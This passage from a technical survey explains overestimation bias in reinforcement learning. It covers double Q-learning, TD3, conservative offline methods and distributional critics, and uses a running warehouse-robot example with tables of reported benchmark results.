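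One generalization of double Q-learning uses one table to select the K actions with the highest estimates, then takes the other table's highest estimate among them. This is ordinary double Q-learning when K is 1, and it overestimates as Q-learning does when K equals the number of actions. An intermediate K can balance that overestimation against double Q-learning's underestimation, but the right value depends on the task.

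The agent acts on noisy estimates whichever target the critic trains on. In double Q-learning, the second table keeps the optimizer's curse out of the targets, but the agent usually takes the action with the highest average across both tables, so the curse still applies to that choice.

### Double DQN

The deep Q-network, or DQN, extended Q-learning to large problems with a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. DQN computes its targets with a target network, an older copy of itself that it replaces every 10,000 steps to keep the targets stable. In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as the second estimator. In their Double DQN, the current network selects the action and the target network evaluates it, which adds almost no computation.

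They also proved that the maximum can be inflated even without random rewards or independent errors. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors sum to zero but their mean square, C, is positive. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). At the robot's junction, the errors were −2, −1 and 3, so C is 4.67 and the bound is 1.53. The actual overestimate was 3. Under the same conditions, a double estimate can have zero error, but this isn't guaranteed.

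DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 games tested. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates rose sharply. But DQN played Pong perfectly despite overestimating, and in Centipede it scored 63% to Double DQN's 21%.

### Deep Double Q-learning

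Double DQN's two networks are far from independent. Each time the current network is copied to the target network, the two are identical, and the method is the same as DQN. Between copies, they differ only in what the current network has learned since, so both contain any overestimate that arose before the last copy. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points.

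DDQL trains two Q-functions, the neural-network equivalents of the two tables, each with its own target network. To update the first Q-function, its target network selects an action and the other Q-function's target network evaluates it. The two Q-functions train on separate minibatches, which are small random samples of stored experience. This makes their errors less alike but not independent, because both samples come from the same memory and the same experience can eventually reach both Q-functions. In the standard version, the Q-functions also share all of the network's layers except the last.

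Nagarajan and colleagues measured overestimation by letting the trained agents play and subtracting the average return they achieved from the average return they had predicted. DDQL overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. Its average score over the course of training was higher in 47 games, and its overall score was 31% higher, but it ran 11% slower.

They then made the two Q-functions more independent by letting them share fewer layers:

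| Layers the two Q-functions share | Overall score compared with Double DQN | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| All but the last | +31% | Usually positive |
| Only the image-processing layers | +32% | Lower, often negative |
| None | +23% | Lowest, often negative |

More independence reduced overestimation but did not always improve the score. The same happened when the Q-functions drew on two separate memories with no experiences in common. When the Q-functions shared most of their layers, overestimation moved closer to zero and the score fell slightly. The score fell a lot when their networks were entirely separate. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that sharing layers helps the network learn useful features, and that separating the Q-functions loses some of this benefit.

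Less frequent updates do not appear to explain DDQL's improvement over Double DQN. DDQL updates its network half as often, but halving Double DQN's updates did not raise its score, and DDQL still overestimated less after its own updates were doubled. DDQL works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles, often use the lower of two critics' estimates instead.

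None of these Atari experiments tested safety. A higher score doesn't show that an agent chose fewer bad gambles. Training also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so losing 1,000 points counted the same as losing one. The overestimation measure covers only actions that the trained agent took. If the agent overrated a dangerous action but never tried it during the evaluation, the error would not appear in the measure.

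### Reward peaks without a maximum

Thrun and Schwartz suggested that eligibility traces should reduce overestimation. Traces pass each prediction error back to several earlier states, so estimates depend more on actual rewards and less on other estimates. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far back the errors reach. But *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (Veselý, Todorov and colleagues, 2026) found that traces can cause a different error, in which a network overrates a path with one large reward.

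Veselý and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. The first gave a reward of 2 at every step and was worth 16.05 after discounting. The second gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps, and was worth 12.81. With λ between about 0.15 and 0.5, the network valued the second path more highly. The researchers explain that a large reward causes a large update to weights that both paths share. The error disappeared when they used RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large updates.

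The rewards were fixed and the network only evaluated the paths, so neither random outcomes nor taking a maximum caused the error, and a double estimator would not correct it. The network may instead have learned too little about the steady path's later rewards, because the training formula multiplies the weight on the error by λ at each successive step. With λ = 0.3, the tenth step counts about 50,000 times less than the first.

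## Pessimistic critics and what they cost

Q-learning can take a maximum because it has a list of actions to compare. A robot that can steer at any angle has no such list, so many agents with continuous actions train an actor, here a neural network that outputs one action for each state. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate for its action. If the critic overrates sharp turns, training pushes the actor toward them.

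### How an actor moves toward the critic's errors

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this drift leads to overestimation. They start with two identical policies and update each with one small training step, one using the critic's estimates and the other using the true values, which no real agent has access to.

- The critic's estimate for the first policy is at least as high as its estimate for the second, because the first step aimed to raise that estimate.
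- The true value of the first policy is at most the true value of the second.

Therefore, if the critic does not underestimate the second policy on average, it must either overestimate the first or estimate it correctly. The proof of the optimizer's curse uses the same two comparisons.

The error can also compound. The actor takes the overrated action more often, the next bootstrap targets include that action's inflated estimate, and the critic's estimate rises further. Fujimoto and colleagues looked for this in DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated walking robots. The critic's average estimate was clearly above the returns the policy actually obtained.

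Double DQN's remedy barely helped in actor-critic methods because the actor changes slowly, so the current network and its older copy give nearly the same estimates. Using two separate actor-critic pairs worked better but still produced overestimates, because both critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates.

### The lower of two critics

Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, TD3, keeps two critics and trains both toward the lower of their estimates:

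target = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)), where a′ is the actor's action in s′

This rule is called clipped double Q-learning. TD3 also updates the actor half as often as the critics, and it adds a little noise to a′ so that a narrow peak in the estimates has less effect.

The minimum of two numbers is their mean minus half the gap between them:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

If the critics estimate 9 and 5, the target uses 5, which is the mean of 7 minus half the gap between them, so disagreement between the critics acts as a penalty. When both estimates are unbiased and have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap is 1.13, and the minimum is too low by 0.56 on average. This is the optimizer's curse with two options, but in the opposite direction.

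That figure assumes the errors did not influence which action the actor chose. Suppose instead that the actor chooses whichever of two equally good actions has the higher estimate from the first critic. On average, the first critic's estimate for that action is then too high by 0.56, the second critic's is unbiased, and the lower of the two is too low by 0.28. With ten actions, the lower estimate is too low by only 0.05. In TD3 the critics' errors are partly shared, so some overestimation can remain.

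Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation to overestimation because low estimates spread less easily, as in Q-learning. They also expect the minimum to favor states whose values the critics estimate reliably, which should make policy updates safer. But the penalty reduces only errors that the critics do not share. If no stored trip along the loading dock includes a fall, both critics may estimate the shortcut at 7, in which case the gap between them is zero and there is no penalty.

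To see what the minimum contributes, Fujimoto and colleagues removed it from TD3 and left everything else in place. The table shows average returns on four simulated robots:

| Robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the minimum made a large difference on three robots and almost none on HalfCheetah. Adding it alone to the basic agent even lowered HalfCheetah's return from 8,401 to 6,470.

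### More critics and an adjustable penalty

With more critics, an agent can use a more general rule:

pessimistic estimate = mean − b × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. For two critics it equals half the gap, so b = 1 gives the minimum that TD3 uses. Setting b to 0 gives the plain average, and a negative b makes the agent optimistic. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a method that takes a weighted average of the minimum and the mean of two critics. A weight of 0.3 on the minimum is the same as b = 0.3.

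Other agents take the lowest of many estimates. Adding critics then adds pessimism, just as adding options makes the optimizer's curse worse.

Clipped double Q-learning is still widely used in agents that collect their own data, according to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data. The tutorial adds that normalizing the network's features or periodically resetting the network might replace some of the method's pessimism.

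### Why fixed data call for pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records without trying new actions. The critic trains only on the recorded actions, but its targets use actions the new policy would take. If the critic overrates an action that nobody tried, the policy shifts toward that action and no experience corrects the estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an exploration bonus would make this worse, because an offline agent cannot collect the data that would shrink the bonus.

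Pessimism can limit how much an agent loses by choosing the wrong option. Suppose each option's estimate lies within a known margin of its true value, and the agent picks the option with the highest lower bound, which is the estimate minus the margin. The chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value, so the agent loses at most twice the best option's margin. If that margin is 0.5, the agent loses at most 1, even if a hundred other options have margins of 20. An agent that picked the highest raw estimate could choose one of those hundred by mistake.

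*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) extends this reasoning to policies. A pessimistic agent can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data don't cover all the others. The guarantee is weak when the data cover the best option poorly. If that option's margin is 20, the agent may lose up to 40 by avoiding it.

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates is not enough to prevent overestimation in offline learning. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared critics' predictions with the returns that the trained policies earned. On one Hopper robot dataset, the minimum of two critics overestimated the return by 26 trillion, and the minimum of 20 still overestimated it by 885,000.

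### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' method, CQL, changes what the critic learns. In addition to fitting its usual targets, the critic minimizes

α × (average estimate of the policy's actions − average estimate of the recorded actions)

where α sets the strength. The first average pushes down the estimates of actions that the policy favors, and the second pushes up those of actions in the data. If the critic is a table, the two effects combine into a simple rule:

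new estimate = target − α × (policy's share / data's share − 1)

Suppose 10% of the trips in the warehouse records use the shortcut and 90% use the longer route, while the policy under evaluation takes each half the time. The usual targets are 7 for the shortcut and 6 for the longer route. With α = 1, the shortcut's estimate falls to 3 and the longer route's rises to 6.44, so the robot now prefers the longer route.

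The policy's average estimate falls from 6.5 to 4.7, which is still above its true value of 4, since the shortcut is worth only 2. At α = 1.5 the average estimate is 3.8, which is a valid lower bound. Kumar and colleagues proved that such a bound holds for the policy's average value if α is large enough. Individual estimates may still be too high, as the one for the longer route is here. Their proofs cover tables and some simpler function approximators, but not deep networks in general.

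CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, not on how dangerous it is. If the recorded drivers rarely braked hard, CQL also lowers its value estimate for hard braking.

CQL did best on mixed data. Kumar and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a set of offline benchmarks on which random actions score about 0 and an expert scores about 100. On the Hopper task, with data that mixed random and expert behavior, CQL scored 110.5, while the best alternative scored 11.1. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched or slightly beat earlier methods. On the Atari game Q*bert, with 1% of the usual data, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for the best alternative.

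CQL keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data, which hurts performance when the data is poor. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's performance fell as the proportion of random behavior in the data rose.

### Offline pessimism in 2025 and 2026

CQL is no longer a leading method. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) compared ten algorithms on nine datasets and counted how many real trials each needed for tuning. No algorithm did well on every dataset. The strongest were ReBRAC, which combines TD3 with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, and IQL, which imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their unified algorithm because its performance did not justify its complexity.

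They also found a version of the optimizer's curse in the tuning. On one dataset, some trained policies had a lower average return than others but a higher return in their best episode. When the tuning procedure tried each policy once, it became more likely to prefer one of these inferior policies as the number of policies it tried increased. A pessimistic critic doesn't prevent this, because the error arises after training.

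In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether offline agents need deliberate pessimism. In their simplest example, the agent's data covers only one of two actions, which gives a reward of 1 half of the time. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always takes that action. Their agent, NEUBAY, instead maximizes its average return over many plausible models of the environment. After deployment, it briefly tries the unknown action and keeps using it if the reward is better. If the reward is worse, the agent loses only a little in this example, but a robot near the edge of a dock might not recover from one such trial.

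Ni and colleagues then added uncertainty penalties of different strengths to NEUBAY:

| Penalty strength | Walking robots (12 tasks) | Walking robots, narrower data (9) | Robot hand (3) | Maze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties lowered the average score in every group. The comparison somewhat favors a penalty of zero, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the agent's other settings without a penalty. There were also large gains that the averages don't show. On one Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

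Conservative methods still perform best on many datasets. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the first group of walking tasks, ahead of CQL's 61.6 but behind the best conservative method's 83.6. It was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets with decent but narrow data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gains from adding another pessimistic component to existing methods.

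How a penalty is distributed can matter more than its size. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) studied a robot arm that trained with its shoulder in four positions around a circle and then had to reach the center from new positions. Rotating the whole scene should not change the values. When the pessimistic estimates respected this symmetry, performance stayed close to optimal even with a penalty about ten times the maximum return. When they violated it, performance was never better than in the symmetric case and fell as the penalty grew.

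Uneven records can break the symmetry between equivalent positions, because a penalty based on coverage will be larger in one than in another. Weltevrede and colleagues, who proved related results for infinitely wide networks, recommend training the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of the same situation.

### Pessimism as risk aversion

A penalty for disagreement can be read as a correction for overestimation or as a preference. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, argue that agents such as TD3 approximately maximize an exponential utility. They treat the critics' estimates as samples of an uncertain value and ask for its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that has the same expected utility. If the uncertain value is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and the utility is −e^(−2bx), then

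certainty equivalent = μ − bσ²

A positive b thus makes the agent averse to uncertainty. O'Donoghue's exploration bonus has the same form with the opposite sign.

The match with TD3 is only approximate, because TD3 subtracts the standard deviation and the formula subtracts the variance. For estimates of 9 and 5, TD3's rule gives 7 − 2 = 5, while the formula with b = 1 gives 7 − 4 = 3. If every reward doubles, TD3's penalty doubles but the variance penalty quadruples, which can change the agent's choice.

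The derivation also assumes that the critics' estimates are unbiased on average. If they are, pessimism lowers the average return. For example, an agent that values an uncertain option at 5, when its unbiased estimate is 7, will choose a known 6 instead and lose 1 on average. But an actor that seeks out high estimates biases them upward, so part of the penalty only cancels that bias and the rest is risk aversion.

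This aversion is to uncertainty in the estimates. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, distinguishes it from aversion to random returns. Suppose a route returns 14 or 0 with equal probability, and both critics have learned that it averages 7. Their estimates are equal, so the penalty is zero and the agent chooses this route over one that always returns 6.

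The penalties accumulate over time just as overestimates do. If half the gap between two otherwise unbiased critics is 0.5 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the total penalty approaches 49.5. A pessimistic agent may end a task too early, because ending it leaves no uncertain future to penalize, whereas van Hasselt's roulette agent would never stop betting.

### One policy to learn, another to explore

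Pessimism can also prevent an agent from collecting the data it needs. Actions that the critics disagree about get low estimates, so the agent avoids them and the disagreement persists. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent can avoid an action without first having a bad experience with it.

Nauman and Cygan's algorithm, DAC, uses two actors to avoid this:

1. The optimistic actor, which favors actions with a high mean plus a bonus for disagreement, chooses what the agent does during training.
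2. The critics learn from that experience, but their targets use the pessimistic actor's actions and a penalty for disagreement.
3. The pessimistic actor trains on the penalized estimates, and it alone acts when the researchers evaluate the agent.

A further penalty keeps the two actors from diverging too much, so the data still cover the actions the pessimistic actor would take. DAC adjusts this penalty and the degree of optimism automatically.

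Nauman and Cygan compared DAC with five other algorithms on 30 simulated walking and manipulation tasks. DAC matched the best competitor's final performance after 60% of the training steps, but took about 15% more computing time than SAC, a common algorithm that also uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Using the optimistic actor for everything cut the score to between 8% and 17% of the full method's, and removing the penalty on drift cut it to between 42% and 77%.

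DAC makes the final policy cautious, but not the training. Like any exploration bonus, the optimistic actor's bonus can lead the agent into danger, though in a simulator a fall only ends the episode early.

### Setting the strength during training

The right amount of pessimism varies between tasks. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) tested three fixed levels of pessimism in an algorithm that discards the highest parts of a predicted distribution of returns. None worked well on all six tasks. The strongest was competitive on only two, and the weakest was much worse on three.

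Their method, ACC, sets the strength by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns that the agent has recently earned:

new β = old β + step size × sum of (observed return − estimate)

A higher β means less pessimism. If the estimates exceed the returns, β falls, which lowers later targets. In the version for TD3, each critic's target gives weight β to that critic's own estimate and weight 1 − β to the lower of the two critics' estimates. With estimates of 9 and 5 and β = 0.5, the higher critic trains on 7 instead of 5.

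ACC matched the best fixed strength on each of the six tasks without separate tuning, and it also improved TD3. The strength it used differed widely between tasks and sometimes changed during training. ACC added minimal computation, but it needs fresh returns, which an offline agent does not have.

This method can adjust in the wrong direction when disasters are rare. Suppose the warehouse robot's pessimistic estimate for the shortcut is 5, and every trip so far has returned 7. Until the robot's first fall, ACC would treat the difference as underestimation and reduce the pessimism, although the true average is 2.

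## Critics that learn the whole distribution of returns

A route that returns 14 or 0 with equal probability has the same average return as one that always returns 7. A penalty for disagreement between critics does not account for this randomness, but a distributional critic can tell the two routes apart because it estimates the probability of each return as well as the average. Researchers have used such critics to reduce overestimation, to explore and to avoid risk. In a well-trained critic, the predicted spread is aleatoric, meaning that it reflects randomness in the returns. An agent that treats this spread as a lack of knowledge can come to prefer gambles.

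### What a quantile critic learns

For each action, a quantile critic outputs a set of numbers, called atoms, that mark the range of likely returns. With 25 atoms, the lowest is the return that 2% of outcomes should fall below, the next is the return for 6%, and so on in steps of 4 percentage points up to 98%. The average of the atoms is the value estimate.

Each atom learns from sampled returns. If its level is τ, training moves it up by an amount proportional to τ when the sample is higher, and down by an amount proportional to 1 − τ when the sample is lower. The atom for the 90% level therefore takes upward steps of 0.9 and downward steps of 0.1. These balance when 10% of the samples lie above it, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. The loss behind these steps is

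loss = τ × (sample − atom) if the sample is higher, or (1 − τ) × (atom − sample) if it is lower

Agents commonly use a version that is smoother for small errors.

A critic with too few atoms can underweight rare disasters or miss them entirely. The warehouse robot's shortcut returns 7 on 95% of trips and −93 on the 5% when it falls, for a true average of 2. In a perfectly trained critic with 25 atoms, only the lowest atom is at −93 and the other 24 are at 7, so the value estimate is 3. With five atoms, the lowest estimates the 10% quantile, so all five are at 7 and the value estimate is 7.

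Most agents bootstrap these samples instead of waiting for complete returns. QR-DQN, a quantile version of DQN, picks the next action whose atoms have the highest mean, as Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*. It then multiplies each of that action's atoms by the discount factor and adds the reward. Picking the highest mean is the same maximum that inflates Q-learning's targets. At the robot's junction, where the estimates were 4, 5 and 9 and every exit was worth 6, QR-DQN would train on a whole distribution that is 3 too high.

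### Does learning a distribution reduce the bias?

Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, argue that it can. Their algorithm, DSAC, has a single critic that describes the return as a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation σ. Fitting both numbers changes how fast the mean moves:

change in mean = learning rate × (target − mean) / σ²

Where returns vary a lot, σ is large and the mean moves slowly, so each update adds less of the target's inflation. In the earlier Q-learning example, one update raised the robot's estimate by 0.39, of which 0.30 was inflation. If σ is 2, DSAC divides both figures by 4.

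But the division also shrinks the correct part of the update, and repeated updates toward an inflated target still reach it. The argument shows that inflation builds up more slowly, but not that it ends up smaller. Slower updates may still help because they average over more targets, which makes the estimates less noisy.

Duan and colleagues measured the average error of the value estimates as a percentage of the true value:

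| Robot | One ordinary critic | Lower of two critics | DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | +15.9% | −10.2% | +5.3% |
| Ant | +9.2% | −4.1% | +3.5% |
| Walker2d | +943.8% | −1.5% | +17.7% |
| HalfCheetah | +1.6% | −1.0% | −0.3% |

DSAC overestimated much less than an ordinary critic, though it still overestimated on three of the four robots. It achieved the highest return on all four. More accurate estimates cannot fully explain those returns, because on Walker2d, using the lower of two critics' estimates was far more accurate than DSAC but got a return of only 5,878, compared with DSAC's 6,920.

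Dividing by the variance also makes the algorithm sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the errors double but the variance quadruples, so each update is half as large even though the values the critic must learn are twice as large. The same team (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported this problem, along with occasional instability, and revised the algorithm in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*. The new version adjusts its updates to the scale of the returns and replaces the random target for the mean with a steadier average. It also trains two distributions and uses the one with the lower mean, which brings back the pessimism that DSAC was meant to replace.

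### How a bonus for spread rewards gambling

A distributional critic lets an agent rank its options in new ways, some of which favor gambles even when the critic is accurate. If the robot ranked its routes by the 90th percentile of their returns, it would choose the shortcut, at 7, over the longer route, at 6, no matter how bad a fall was.

Adding a bonus for spread can be just as harmful. The shortcut's returns have a standard deviation of 21.8, nearly all of it due to the falls. If the robot adds 0.2 standard deviations to each mean, the shortcut's score rises from 2 to 6.4, while the longer route, which always returns 6, stays at 6. The robot now prefers the shortcut because the possibility of falling increases the shortcut's bonus.

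Mavrin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a bandit task with ten actions. The best action's payoffs had a standard deviation of 1, and the other nine actions' payoffs had a standard deviation of 5. An agent that ranked actions by mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation failed to settle on the best one. Suppose the best action pays 1.5 on average and another pays 0. If the agent adds one standard deviation to each mean, the best action scores 2.5 and the other scores 5. More data would shrink an ordinary exploration bonus, but here it makes the scores more accurate without changing their order.

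Their remedy makes the bonus fade by multiplying the spread by

c × √(log t / t)

where t is the time step and c sets the strength. With c = 1, the multiplier is 0.21 after 100 steps, and the two scores become 1.71 and 1.07, so the agent now prefers the better action. But the multiplier depends only on time. An action that the agent has never tried loses its bonus as fast as a familiar one, and until the bonus is negligible, the noisy action still gets five times as much of it as the steady one.

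The full method also counts only the spread above the median, since a possible high return is a better reason to explore than a possible low one. The shortcut then gets no bonus, because all its returns above the median are 7, but a gamble with a rare large gain still gets one. On 49 Atari games, the method's cumulative reward was 483% higher than QR-DQN's on average, with notable gains in hard games such as Venture and Montezuma's Revenge. In CARLA, a driving simulator, it reached near-optimal safety rewards about twice as fast.

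### Why random returns are a poor guide to what the agent doesn't know

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often to illustrate the difference between uncertainty about an average and variability in outcomes. As the flips accumulate, a Bayesian observer grows more certain that the chance of heads is about 0.5. A distributional critic trained on the same flips moves toward a distribution in which 0 and 1 are equally likely, which is the widest possible spread.

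They also proved that confusing the two can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. Their lemma concerns Thompson sampling, an exploration method in which the agent draws a plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. In the lemma, the agent already knows the reward distributions of its two actions. One gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always gives 1 − ε, with ε < 0.5.

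- If the agent draws from its beliefs about the averages, it always draws 0.5 for the gamble and 1 − ε for the sure payoff. It takes the sure payoff every time.
- If the agent draws from the distribution of returns, it draws 1 for the gamble half the time and takes it. Each time, it loses 0.5 − ε on average.

Over T steps, the second agent therefore loses at least ½ × (½ − ε) × T. With ε = 0.1, it loses at least 200 over 1,000 steps, and further learning would not reduce this loss because the agent has nothing left to learn.

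Payoffs in the lemma lie between 0 and 1, which limits the loss per step, but the warehouse robot's losses have no such limit. If the robot draws from the shortcut's return distribution, it draws a 7 on 95% of trips and takes the shortcut, although the longer route returns 4 more on average. It would take the shortcut just as often if the penalty for a fall were 10,000 instead of 100.

Osband and colleagues propose measuring ignorance with an ensemble of networks instead. Each network's prediction is the sum of a trained part and a fixed random function. Training makes the networks agree wherever there is data, but elsewhere their predictions usually differ because their random functions do. Without these functions, an ensemble that has only ever observed rewards of zero may predict zero everywhere, and its agreement would be mistaken for knowledge. For linear models with normally distributed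 noise, the method draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. With deep networks it is approximate, and it requires training several of them.

### Measuring both kinds of uncertainty

An agent may need both measures, one to decide where to explore and the other to avoid risk. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from two quantile networks that represent different plausible fits to the same data:

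epistemic variance = half the average squared difference between matching atoms

aleatoric variance = covariance between the two networks' atoms

Suppose each network has two atoms. For the route that returns 14 or 0, both networks output 0 and 14. Matching atoms are equal, so the epistemic variance is 0, while the covariance is 49, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 7. For a route with a steady but poorly known return, one network might output 9 and 9 and the other 5 and 5. The epistemic variance is then 8 and the covariance is 0. In unfamiliar states, the spread of a single network's atoms would mix randomness in the return with estimation error, because errors in the atoms also spread them out.

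Their agent subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean and uses the epistemic uncertainty for Thompson sampling. They tested it on a small grid with a windy cliff. A path along the ledge returned 4.8 on average, with a 5% chance that the wind would knock the agent off, and a safe path always returned 4. QR-DQN fell most often, partly because it explored with random actions. The agent that separated the two uncertainties learned to take the safe path and fell least. A version that used the plain spread of the atoms also learned the safe path, but more slowly and after more falls.

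The ledge was the better path on average, so QR-DQN made no mistake in taking it. The cautious agent gave up an average of 0.8 in return per trip to avoid falling, which is risk aversion rather than a correction for overestimation.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OVD-Explorer*, apply a similar idea to continuous actions. They compare an optimistic estimate of an action's return with a cautious estimate of its return distribution, and ask how much of the distribution lies below the optimistic estimate. In the simplest version of their formula, this share is

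Φ(2β × epistemic standard deviation / aleatoric standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β sets the degree of optimism. With β = 1 and an epistemic standard deviation of 1, an action with an aleatoric standard deviation of 2 scores 0.84, and one with 10 scores 0.58. The agent thus prefers to explore where it has much to learn and the outcomes are not too noisy.

In a navigation task with a single reward of 100 at the goal and more noise in some areas than others, this agent averaged 59 over five runs, while an optimistic agent that ignored the noise averaged 3. On five simulated robot tasks with added noise, this agent averaged 423 and the other 270, but most of that gap came from one task, balancing a double pendulum. A comparable agent without optimistic exploration averaged 408 on the robot tasks, so seeking out uncertainty helped only slightly there.

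### Truncated Quantile Critics

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, use the distribution to make the targets more pessimistic. Their algorithm, TQC, usually has five critics with 25 atoms each. It builds a target as follows:

1. It pools the 125 atoms that the critics predict for the next action and sorts them.
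2. It drops the highest ones. With a setting of two per critic, it drops the top 10 and keeps 115.
3. It multiplies the remaining atoms by the discount factor and adds the reward. All five critics train on the result.

The actor still trains on the average of all 125 atoms. The critics have already learned from truncated targets, so truncating again would apply the penalty twice.

Pooling lets the algorithm remove more atoms from a critic that is unusually optimistic about a particular action. Within a single case, one critic supplied on average 35% of the dropped atoms and another only 9%. The critic that lost the most atoms differed from case to case, so over all the data the critics lost about equally many. Which atoms are dropped therefore depends on disagreement between critics as well as the spread within each one.

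TQC earned more than TD3 and SAC on all five robots that Kuznetsov and colleagues tested. The table gives average returns and the best number of atoms to drop, which they chose separately for each robot:

| Robot | TD3 | SAC | TQC | Atoms dropped per critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,310 | 2,860 | 3,710 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,120 | 12,410 | 18,090 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 5,110 | 5,760 | 7,030 | 2 |
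| Ant | 5,680 | 6,160 | 8,010 | 2 |
| Humanoid | 5,400 | 7,760 | 9,540 | 2 |

On HalfCheetah, TQC worked best when it dropped no atoms, so its gain there didn't come from truncation. TQC also has more critics and larger networks than SAC, and in Kuznetsov and colleagues' tests, a quantile critic improved SAC even without truncation. Truncation was essential on Humanoid and Walker2d, though, where dropping two or three atoms per critic worked best. Dorka and colleagues' ACC uses recent returns to adjust the number of dropped atoms, and so the degree of pessimism, during training. The full version of TQC took about 3.4 times as long to train as SAC.

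### What truncation does to a fair gamble

Truncation lowers the estimate of a random outcome even if every critic is exactly right. Suppose a gamble returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its expected return is 5. Each of five critics has 25 atoms, with 12 at 0, 12 at 10, and a middle one that can lie anywhere in between, which we place at 5. The 125 pooled atoms sum to 625. Dropping the ten highest, which are all at 10, leaves 115 atoms with a mean of 525/115, or about 4.57. Truncation doesn't lower the estimate of a certain return of 4.7, because all its atoms are equal. An agent choosing between paths to the two will therefore take the certain 4.7 and get 0.3 less on average than the gamble would return.

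This happens only when the gamble is at least one step ahead, because truncation affects only the targets. If the agent could choose between the gamble and the sure payoff directly, the actor would compare their untruncated means, 5 and 4.7. The effect grows with distance. The critic at the previous step learns the truncated distribution, and the next target truncates it again, so the gamble's estimated value from two steps away is only about 4.1.

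This caution protects TQC much better against imaginary rare gains than against real rare losses. For a gamble that pays 100 with 5% probability and otherwise nothing, each critic has one atom at 100. The top ten pooled atoms include all five of these, so dropping them lowers the estimate from 4 to 0. The shortcut along the dock has the same spread, but its rare outcome is a loss. The ten atoms dropped there are all sevens, and the estimate falls only from 3 to 2.65.

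### Stochastic Actor-Critic

Another option is to penalize spread in both directions. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, does this with a single critic that predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The algorithm, STAC, uses

pessimistic estimate = mean − β × standard deviation

for both the targets and the actor. The standard deviation covers only one step of randomness. It includes the next reward and the next state, but replaces everything after that with an average.

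Özalp argues that this spread also captures the errors behind overestimation. As the actor changes, it exploits small errors in the critic in unpredictable ways, so the targets vary even in a deterministic environment. Under some assumptions about the critic's distribution, the overestimation from one update is at most

γ × (largest variance among the next actions) / (2α̃)

averaged over the possible next states, where a smaller α̃ means that the policy concentrates more on the actions with the highest estimates. A large enough β cancels this error. In practice, Özalp chose β for each task by trial.

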